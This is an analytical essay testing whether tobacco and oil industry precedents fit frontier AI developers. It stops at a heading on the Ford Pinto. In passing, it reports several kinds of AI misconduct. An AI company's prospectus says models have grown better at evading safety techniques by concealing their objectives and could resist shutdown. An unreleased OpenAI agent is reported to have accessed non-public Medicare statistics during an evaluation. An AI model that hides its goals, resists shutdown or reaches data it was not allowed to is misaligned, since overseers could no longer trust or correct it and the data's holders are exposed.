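# Where corporate hazard precedents fail as analogies for frontier AI developers

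## How arguments from corporate precedent work

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier models are the strongest of a wider class called foundation models, which take enormous amounts of data and computing power to make and serve as the base for many applications, from chatbots to programming tools. Some of the people who run these companies say openly that the technology could threaten humanity. Critics and some officials respond by comparing AI developers to companies that kept selling products they knew were dangerous, commonly tobacco and oil companies. They argue that society has already passed judgment on those companies and that the same judgment fits AI developers. A past case used in this way is called a precedent.

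*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a cautious version of the comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on governing generative AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. The resulting report came out nine months later and drew lessons from the early internet, the tobacco industry and the oil industry. The lessons from tobacco and oil are mostly about information. A company usually knows more about its product's dangers than outsiders do and has commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a government should require disclosure and let outsiders check the company's claims. The writers say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Their conclusion does not depend on shared motives, because an honest company also knows more than its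 regulator.

In June 2026, a climate reporter writing in The New Republic compared Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's new proposal for regulating companies like his own to oil producers' past support for climate action. Before the 2015 Paris climate talks, Saudi Aramco, Shell and other producers announced their support for an effective agreement. Many backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way of introducing, and even the more climate-conscious companies kept lobbying against laws they disliked. The comparison implies that a company's warning about its own product proves little about its good faith.

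The article also names two differences between AI and oil companies. Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have been among the most vocal in warning about their own products, while oil executives were not. The world also does not depend on language models, whereas abruptly cutting off fossil fuels would be an economic disaster. The first difference helps the AI companies, since it is hard to accuse them of hiding dangers they keep announcing. The second hurts them, because they cannot argue, as an oil company can, that modern life would stop without their product. A list of differences between AI and oil is therefore no defence by itself, since each difference may weaken or strengthen the case against AI companies.

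### Which differences count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. With tobacco and AI in the slots, it goes like this:

1. Frontier AI developers resemble tobacco companies in certain known respects.
2. Tobacco companies acted wrongly.
3. Therefore frontier AI developers act wrongly too, or in some similar way.

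Tobacco is the precedent and AI developers are the target. The first line lists the features they share, and the third gives the inferred verdict. The premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it, and the hard part is judging how strong that support is.

Counting similarities and differences doesn't show how strong an argument from analogy is, because some of them have no bearing on the conclusion. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do. Differences can be irrelevant too. For example, tobacco is a plant and a language model is software, but this doesn't affect whether either seller did wrong.

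The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test, under which an analogy fails if someone shows that the two cases differ in an essential property. This test is closer to right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, which properties are essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. For a moral conclusion, the essential properties are the ones that made the conduct wrong.

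Courts routinely need to know the reason for an earlier ruling to tell whether it applies to a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives an example from the law of rape. Suppose the courts have held that a woman's consent is void if the man obtained it by impersonating her husband, and a new case involves a man who impersonated her boyfriend. If the reason for the earlier ruling was that people share physical intimacy with one particular person, the ruling applies to the new case too. If the reason was that the deception led her into adultery, an act different in kind from the one she agreed to, the analogy fails, however alike the two situations look.

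Legal practice also suggests a useful limit on excuses. A court may decline to follow a precedent by pointing to a new fact, but not to one that was already present in the earlier case, because that would imply that the earlier court got it wrong. Cigarette makers could also plead willing customers, jobs, tax revenue or determined competitors, so an AI developer that wants to distinguish its case from theirs needs to point to something they lacked.

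Common-law courts must sometimes follow a decision they believe is mistaken, but moral critics never have to. Someone who thinks the world was too hard on the tobacco companies can reject the second premise. Tobacco is a popular precedent because few people reject that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary moral reasoning, an analogy ties a disputed case to one whose merits are relatively clear.

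A difference between two cases can strengthen or weaken the argument for giving them the same verdict. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a paper on the logic of precedent, treats a decided case as ranking the reasons for its outcome above the reasons against it. A new decision is acceptable only if it leaves the whole collection of cases consistent. Let F be the facts that counted against the tobacco companies and D the facts in their favour. A verdict against them means that F outweighed D. If every fact in F also applies to another company, and it has nothing in its favour beyond D, consistency requires the same verdict. If there are further facts against it, or some of the facts in D are missing, the verdict holds *a fortiori*, meaning with greater force. A difference helps the defence only if it removes something from F or adds something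 to D.

AI developers deny the dangers of their products less than the tobacco companies did, which weakens the case against them, but they may endanger far more people, which strengthens it. The precedent therefore doesn't settle the verdict, and anyone judging AI developers has to weigh the reasons again.

### The verdict on tobacco and oil

Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Bommasani and colleagues mention a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported research bodies that reliably called for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The companies lobbied to keep the first American warning label, introduced in 1966, to a single line, and they fought a South Dakota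 bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. In 1998, the four largest companies signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Estimates of what they had to pay over the first 25 years range from $200 billion to $240 billion.

The judgment against the tobacco companies rests on several elements. They knew that smoking was deadly, so the harm was not an innocent mistake. They concealed what they knew, so smokers made their choice on false information. People fell ill and died. The justification was weak because smokers got only some pleasure, much of it relief from a craving that cigarettes had created, and the companies got profits. The companies could have withdrawn cigarettes or tried to make them less harmful. Investigators could trace the damage to a particular product and a handful of sellers. Because all of these elements were present, nobody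 had to decide which would have been enough alone. A critic of AI developers does have to decide, because some of the elements are missing or in dispute.

The oil industry is a closer precedent than tobacco in one respect, because it had a forecast of harm, whereas smoking was already killing people when the tobacco companies denied it. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and cause serious environmental damage worldwide. Researchers at Exxon, now ExxonMobil, later modelled the course of global warming with "63%-83% accuracy", according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the trade association published a booklet promoting more fossil fuel, six months after an engineer had warned its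 own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The case suggests that a company can act wrongly when harm is only predicted, and can wrong whole populations as well as its customers. It is a weaker match for what AI developers know, because the oil companies' projections agreed with those of independent academics, but experts disagree about the gravest AI risks. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found some who thought these risks were decades away and others who expected harm on the scale of whole societies within months.

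### Misuse and loss of control

The harms that AI developers are accused of risking would also come about differently from lung cancer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts these dangers by who or what bears the main responsibility. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid, and the system may work exactly as its developer intended. In loss of control, a system acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and they cannot readily stop it. (Grey and Segerie call this category misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not want.) In systemic risks, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power, responsibility is spread across so many actors that ordinary accountability breaks down.

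Smoking kills customers who use the product in the normal way, which isn't much like either misuse or loss of control of AI. In a misuse case, a wrongdoer uses the product to harm others and shares the blame with the company. If developers lose control of an AI, there may be no other human wrongdoer, and the complaint against the developer is then more like one about a defective product. A precedent that fits one of these dangers may therefore fit the other badly.

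The accusation usually concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or even human extinction. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow humanity to recover, and they call permanent harms "existential". AI has caused neither so far. It has caused plenty of smaller harm, and Bommasani and colleagues list scams, non-consensual sexual images, biased outputs and privacy violations among the risks with clear evidence. AI developers therefore can't claim a clean record, though they can say that the most serious harm they are accused of risking is still a prediction.

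### Where the cases come apart

The California report concedes two differences between AI and its historical cases, which include pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. The first is that computing technologies cross borders, as climate change and biological threats do. A government can regulate pesticides, building codes and seat belts within its own territory, and this is largely true of tobacco too, apart from some smuggling. The difference matters a great deal to a legislator, since California can enforce a seat-belt law more easily than it can contain a model released abroad. But it affects only the remedy, because whether a company is acting wrongly does not depend on how easily a state can stop it.

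Bommasani and colleagues' other concession is about choice, and this one does change the verdict. People can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt or not smoking, but once AI systems are in wide use, individuals "cannot meaningfully 'opt out'" of the effects on society. The smoker's choice was about the best defense the tobacco companies had, even though they had weakened it by misleading him. An AI developer cannot offer that defense to someone who has never used a chatbot but could still die in an engineered pandemic. On choice, the AI developer looks worse than the cigarette maker. Leaded gasoline and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, are closer precedents because they reached people who had never bought the products.

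Some of those who commented on a draft of the California study thought the comparison was unfair. They argued that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco or fossil fuel companies because they publish safety reports, organise outside attempts to break their models and write frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. This is a reasonable reply to a charge of concealment, and these practices may show some effort to make the product safer. But the objection doesn't address how strong the justification is, or the people who bear the risk without having chosen it. Even on openness, the record was mixed at the time. A 2024 index of 14 major developers, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, gave them an average of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about what they were doing to reduce them. Scoring low on transparency is still different from paying to create false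 doubt.

The table compares the elements of the tobacco verdict with the position of AI developers. It also includes two elements that are easy to overlook in the smoker's case: who bears the risk, and whether anyone can repair the loss.

| Element | Tobacco companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Their own research confirmed the harm | They warn of catastrophe; experts disagree about how likely it is |
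| Concealment | Public doubt, private certainty | Leading executives announce the danger; disclosure of safeguards is patchy |
| Actual harm | Disease and death over decades | Documented smaller harms; catastrophe is a prediction |
| Justification | Smokers' pleasure, company profits | Hoped-for gains in medicine, science and productivity |
| Safer course | Withdraw or change the cigarette | Delay, restrict or add safeguards, with uncertain effect |
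| Who bears the risk | Mainly customers, whom the companies misled | Everyone, customer or not |
| Repair | Large payments, long after the fact | Possible for smaller harms; impossible after extinction |
| Traceable cause | One kind of product, a few sellers | Several developers, and perhaps a criminal user or a system out of control |

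## Companies that admit the danger instead of denying it

AI developers seem better placed to deny concealment than any other element of the tobacco verdict. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Cigarette executives in the 1950s would probably not have signed a similar statement about lung cancer.

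In a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, Amodei said he talks so much about the dangers of AI because companies like his could otherwise end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew about dangers, did not talk about them and certainly did not prevent them. Talking about dangers avoids the silence he criticised, but it does not by itself prevent harm. Anthropic's response on prevention is its safety work. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes about 60 research teams there that look for threats, build safeguards and study the economic effects of AI. Whether that work prevents enough harm is a separate question from whether the company is honest.

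### What Anthropic told investors

The most formal admission so far is in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the full document, called an S-1, became public on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. SpaceX, which listed in June, had 38 pages of risk factors.

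Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people within the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned might decline as a result. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports warnings that models could resist shutdown and that new ones could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate properly. Anthropic said it works to reduce such risks but could give no assurance of success.

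Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and trading began on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the sale the largest share offering in history and reports that, together with private placements, it raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. They still hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

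Most of the 93 pages cover troubles that any fast-growing company might have, such as staff, computing power, dependence on a few large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon, rather than catastrophe. The blogger thezvi, who read the document closely and takes extinction seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. So the prospectus does admit the danger, but more mildly than the headlines suggested.

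### Leaders who deny it, and an incident disclosed late

Some technology executives dismiss the danger. The journalist Lovely (2024) collected their statements in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical", and in 2024 he said that nothing the field would work on in the next year was close to an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only sitting head of a Big Tech company who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk.

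Statements also change as companies grow. In 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 doesn't mention extinction.

The tobacco companies concealed a danger they knew about. To show that Meta is doing the same, and not just denying a danger, a critic would need evidence that its leaders privately believe what they publicly dismiss. The closest evidence in Lovely's account comes from a book by the reporter Cade Metz, which describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings because he worried about how lawmakers would see companies like Facebook. That gives Zuckerberg a motive for wanting Musk to say less, but it doesn't show that he thought Musk was right.

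Company leaders who sincerely deny a danger can still be at fault. If well-informed outsiders keep describing a serious danger, the leaders have a duty to look into it, and those who decline to can't later plead ignorance. The charge against them would be negligence, which is less serious than deceit.

OpenAI's delay in reporting a breach in Australia shows a different lapse in candour. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model running as an agent during an evaluation gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company said the model had not accessed any personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon,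 apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, said OpenAI should have informed the government sooner even with partial information, and expressed support for mandatory reporting of such breaches.

A delay of a few weeks followed by an apology is very different from decades of paying to create doubt. But the episode shows that a company can speak openly about AI's danger to humanity and still be slow to report what its own system recently did. Specific reports are often more useful than general warnings. A ministry can do very little with a warning that AI may be dangerous, but if it learns that an agent has got into its website, it knows what to inspect and repair. The information the tobacco companies hid was also specific, consisting of research results about a product already on sale. A fair test of an AI developer's openness should therefore give more weight to incident reports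 and evaluation results than to essays about extinction.

### Deceiving people and exposing them

A company that hides the danger of its product wrongs people by deceiving them and by exposing them to harm. Either wrong can happen without the other. A company might lie about a danger that later turns out not to exist, which deceives its customers without injuring them. Or it might post an honest notice that its boiler could explode but keep running it next to a school, which exposes people to harm without deceiving them.

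When a company truthfully warns of a danger, people who hear the warning are not misled as smokers were. Admitting the danger can also help regulators act sooner. The first American warning label on cigarettes came twelve years after the 1954 study, and an AI company that announces the danger before a catastrophe isn't causing that kind of delay.

If a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, the company doesn't reduce that risk by announcing it. The risk falls only if somebody acts on the announcement, for instance if the company adds safeguards, a customer declines to use the model, or a legislature restricts it.

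Admitting the danger also puts the company at a legal disadvantage, because it establishes that the company knew of the risk. Lawyers distinguish negligence, where someone should have noticed a risk, from recklessness, where they noticed it and went ahead. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". People who sued tobacco companies relied heavily on internal documents to show what the executives had known, whereas anyone who accuses Anthropic of recklessness can start from a public filing.

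Knowing about a risk is less damning than knowing about a harm. Cigarette makers knew that their product was killing people, while Anthropic has admitted only that AI could. After that admission, the company can no longer claim that it was unaware of the danger. It would also struggle to claim that the danger is too small to matter, because Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reports. Its whole defence therefore rests on two replies that the definition of recklessness still allows. It can say that it is not disregarding the risk, since it spends heavily on safety, and that AI's potential benefits to medicine and the economy justify the risk.

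A company that admits a danger is less blameworthy than one that knows the same things and hides them, because the secretive company is guilty of deception as well as of exposing people to the danger. Candour makes a company look worse only in comparison with one that sincerely denies the danger, and a company that denies it after ignoring good evidence is negligent. It may still seem perverse to blame a company more for being honest, since its lawyers will then advise it to say nothing and the public will lose the warnings. But this worry about incentives is a better argument about law than about blame. A legislature might sensibly bar the use of incident reports against the companies that file them, and this would not imply that those companies did nothing wrong.

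### Who gets the warning

A warning protects people who can act on it. Anthropic addressed its fullest warning to investors, who can decline to invest. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist quoted by Boston 25 News, says the rules require companies to set out the risks clearly so that people can decide whether to help finance the business. So Anthropic describes many of the dangers by their effect on the company. It says an accident with any frontier AI, even another firm's, could bring reputational damage, a public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

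An investor can lose no more than his stake, so extinction would cost him no more, as an investor, than an ordinary bankruptcy. thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors therefore have no financial reason to demand a further discount for the deaths, and share prices can't be expected to deter a company from taking a risk when almost all the harm would fall on other people.

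Buyers of the shares will have little influence over how Anthropic handles the danger. The founders keep control through a special class of stock, and public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

AI developers tell users much less about the danger than they tell investors. ChatGPT has long carried a notice beneath its text box that it can make mistakes. Cigarette packets, by contrast, carry the gravest warning about smoking. The difference is partly defensible, because smoking endangers the smoker, whereas asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't noticeably raise the user's own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

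Everyone else has heard the warning through interviews, essays and speeches. Most of them can't protect themselves by declining the product, so they can use the warning only as voters, and it helps them only if their governments respond. In the United States the response has been poor. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report from September 2026. The companies aren't to blame for a president who ignores them, but they know that the public still lacks protection, and they can't act as though the warning had provided it.

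### What candour did for the tobacco companies

Tobacco companies eventually sold cigarettes with public warnings too, so lawsuits against them can test how much a warning changes a verdict. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued several cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. Her family continued the case. A jury found that one of the makers, Liggett, should have warned her before 1966, when labels became compulsory. But it assigned 80% of the responsibility to her because she had chosen to smoke, which defeated that claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises about safety in its advertising.

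In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1969 federal law on cigarette labels blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings. This made it harder to challenge the sale of a deadly product that carried the official notice, and it protected companies that had lobbied to keep the first label weak. Smokers could still sue over false statements, broken promises and conspiracy to hide the facts. The Court was interpreting a statute, not making a moral judgment, but the result roughly tracks the difference between deceiving people and exposing them to danger.

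An AI developer's warnings would give it less legal protection than cigarette makers got from theirs. The cigarette makers' protection came from an act of Congress, and a company can't get the same protection by describing the danger in interviews. The older common-law defence, that the injured person accepted the risk, works only against someone who knew of the danger and voluntarily took it on. That might apply to a shareholder who read the prospectus and later lost money, but not to a bystander.

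Philip Morris is a closer parallel because it made the admission itself. In October 1999 the company acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. A year later it said it agreed with that consensus, but it kept selling Marlboro. Adults who started smoking after that had much weaker grounds to complain that Philip Morris had misled them about cancer. But the admission came too late for people who were already addicted, and the cigarettes were as deadly as before. The admission also did not clear the company of liability for its past conduct. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found Philip Morris and other companies liable for a fraud lasting decades.

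Admitting that a product is dangerous is not a full defence for selling it. Tobacco companies admitted the dangers of smoking around the turn of the century, but few of the industry's critics think this made selling cigarettes blameless. Those who do usually argue that informed adults choose to smoke, a defence that AI developers lack.

The timing of the admissions favours AI developers. Philip Morris admitted the danger in 1999, some 45 years after the main evidence appeared and a year after it had agreed to pay the states. Amodei and Altman gave their warnings before any catastrophe, so nobody has died in a catastrophe they kept quiet about. Yet an early warning also removes an excuse, because a company that foresees a disaster still has a chance to avoid causing it, whereas Philip Morris could do nothing in 1999 for the smokers it had already killed.

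### Whether the warnings are marketing

Philip Morris also came to support federal regulation of tobacco. Rivals nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the brand everybody already knew. Congress passed it in 2009, giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes that it had lacked. A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, but it is a good reason to read the details.

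Critics suspect AI developers of something similar. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the most direct comparison with tobacco in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. He recounts that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI executives do the reverse and draw attention to enormous future dangers, but he thinks the effect is the same, since politicians who had been discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information began to discuss extinction instead. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated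 the extinction warning that September, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

The Los Angeles Times published several different accusations from people interviewed by the Associated Press. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the large companies are using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of extinction draws attention from present dangers such as military AI, which is already being used to kill people. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, says the companies aren't asking for more oversight from the centre and want to choose their own evaluators instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared a catastrophe, thinks the companies' talk uses up political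 will that could have gone into stopping them.

One of these accusations could be true while another is false. Kokotajlo believes that the danger is real and that the companies are calming the public's alarm about it, which is nearly the opposite of saying that they invented the danger to sell software. Shoker's complaint could be correct even if every executive is sincere, because attention is limited whatever the motives of those competing for it.

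The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects every version of the claim that the warnings are a commercial trick. He argues that people with no company to promote are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, has also become a campaigner. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Alexander adds that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei, for example, was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry.

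This is strong evidence that the fear is genuine and that companies didn't make it up, but weaker evidence about why they say what they do now. A person can sincerely believe something and also notice that saying it is good for business, and a belief from 2013 can't explain the wording of a 2026 prospectus. Both attitudes can exist in one company. Alexander himself repeats a story from The New Yorker in which a policy adviser showed OpenAI's executives how to avert a catastrophic arms race, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how it could raise more money and win.

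Lovely replies to the critics by arguing that if talk of extinction served the industry, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Huang should be joining in, but they play the danger down. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047, the Californian safety bill. His argument works well against the idea of an industry-wide plot but less well against Rolfes's moat argument, because the companies' interests differ. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and wants as many buyers as possible, while a leading AI company might gain from rules that are expensive to follow.

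AI companies are open to blame whether or not their warnings are sincere, so sincerity matters less to the moral verdict than the heated argument about it suggests. If the warnings are sincere, the companies are knowingly exposing people to a grave danger and have to justify it. If the companies are exaggerating for profit, the danger is smaller, but they are deceiving the public by overstating it, whereas tobacco companies denied the danger of their products.

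The draft rules a company supports can help show whether it is frightened or wants protection from competitors. A company seeking protection should favour rules that burden small rivals, while a frightened one should accept rules that bind itself, with inspectors it didn't pick. SB 1047 doesn't fit either theory well. It was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it offered little protection from small competitors, and OpenAI opposed it even though its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Stosz's observation about hand-picked evaluators also counts against the companies, at least until they accept evaluators appointed by somebody else.

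Decisions that hurt a company's business are better evidence of sincerity than statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and held back a new one after it did badly in safety evaluations, and that Altman signalled the company would not go ahead with its own share sale while the risks were mounting. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have published another essay for much less. But these decisions followed embarrassing incidents with OpenAI's agents, and the company may only have been trying to avoid another scandal. A pause that began before anything had gone wrong, and lasted while competitors gained customers, would be stronger evidence.

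Internal documents would be the best evidence of what executives believe, as they were for tobacco, where the memos contradicted the advertisements. The AI equivalent would be documents showing that executives privately think the danger is remote while they warn of extinction in public, or that they privately think it is worse than they admit. An employee of one leading company told Lovely that the concern is usually genuine in private.

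What a company tells investors is a rougher check on whether its warnings are mainly advertising for a powerful product. If they were, the company should warn most forcefully when talking to the people whose money it wants. Anthropic seems to have done the opposite, if thezvi is right about how briefly its prospectus deals with extinction. That counts against the advertising theory, but it is also a little worrying, because it suggests that the company warns least forcefully when it has the most to lose from being believed.

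## Hindsight, outcome bias and moral luck in past verdicts

The public passed judgment on most of the companies in these comparisons after their products had hurt people. Jurors in the cigarette trials knew that the smoker had developed cancer, and anyone who reads Exxon's old climate forecasts today knows that the planet has warmed since. People who judge AI developers don't yet know how the technology will turn out. Knowing that harm followed a decision makes the danger look easier to foresee and the decision look worse, so a critic who applies an old verdict to AI developers may be repeating an error.

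The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* finds two errors in negligence cases. Hindsight bias is overestimating how foreseeable an event was because one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A juror who estimates the odds correctly may still show outcome bias by condemning a sensible decision because it turned out badly.

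### How people judge when they know the ending

In the classic 1975 experiment on hindsight, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students in Israel read short accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence saying which outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups. Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory on average, while those told that the British had won gave them 57.2%. Whichever outcome the extra sentence named, students rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points across all the events.

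Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, they still rated the outcome they had read about 9.2 points too likely.

The ending also changed which facts readers thought were important. The account of the war mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, and this mattered much more to readers who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight can distort how people read a company's archive in the same way. An engineer's warning about a valve stands out once the valve has killed someone, even if it was filed with a hundred warnings about parts that never failed. A historian of the oil industry will similarly go straight to the 1968 report about melting ice caps. But hindsight can't account for the whole case against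 Exxon, because the company was contradicting its own research at the time.

The evidence for hindsight bias is good, but some replications have failed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, but the other two attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. A meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a moderate average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. Hindsight therefore probably makes past disasters look more foreseeable than they were, but this evidence doesn't justify subtracting a fixed 10.8 points from every old verdict.

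Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for outcome bias separately from hindsight by telling people the odds, so that they didn't have to estimate them. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's average score was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the decision and the information behind it were the same.

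Another experiment used a gamble instead of a medical decision. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, and a roulette wheel settled the result. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. After the first experiment, most of the people Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings had depended on them. Twenty students is a tiny sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the bias again when they repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and a preregistered plan (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*).

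A bad outcome is sometimes evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey say that if we know only that a space shuttle has crashed, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome is useful evidence. An outcome is most useful when the decision-maker is hiding what he knew, as the tobacco companies were, and least useful once his files are open. Outsiders can't yet use outcomes to judge an AI developer's decision to risk a catastrophe, so they depend more on what the company discloses.

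### The same precaution, before and after a flood

Lawyers often define reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss the accident would cause. A defendant who skipped the precaution was negligent if B was less than P × L. A jury applying the formula must use the value of P that the defendant should have estimated before the accident.

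Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can set aside a known outcome when judging an earlier decision. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could hire an operator to watch the bridge all winter and raise it if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before the bridge's first winter. Others heard nearly identical evidence as a trial, after the city had decided against the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

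Only 24% of the students at the hearing wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of those at the trial held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge also warned some of the trial students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. This made no difference, since 56% of them still found against the city.

The students at the hearing had a defensible view, since a witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, and never as high as the new bridge. Yet most of the students at the trial thought the city negligent for taking the same view. The gap may be larger or smaller in real courts, because trials and planning hearings are different settings and students working alone are not a jury. But the study is a good reason to ask, for any corporate precedent, how a fair-minded person would have judged the company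 a year before the disaster.

### The Ford Pinto

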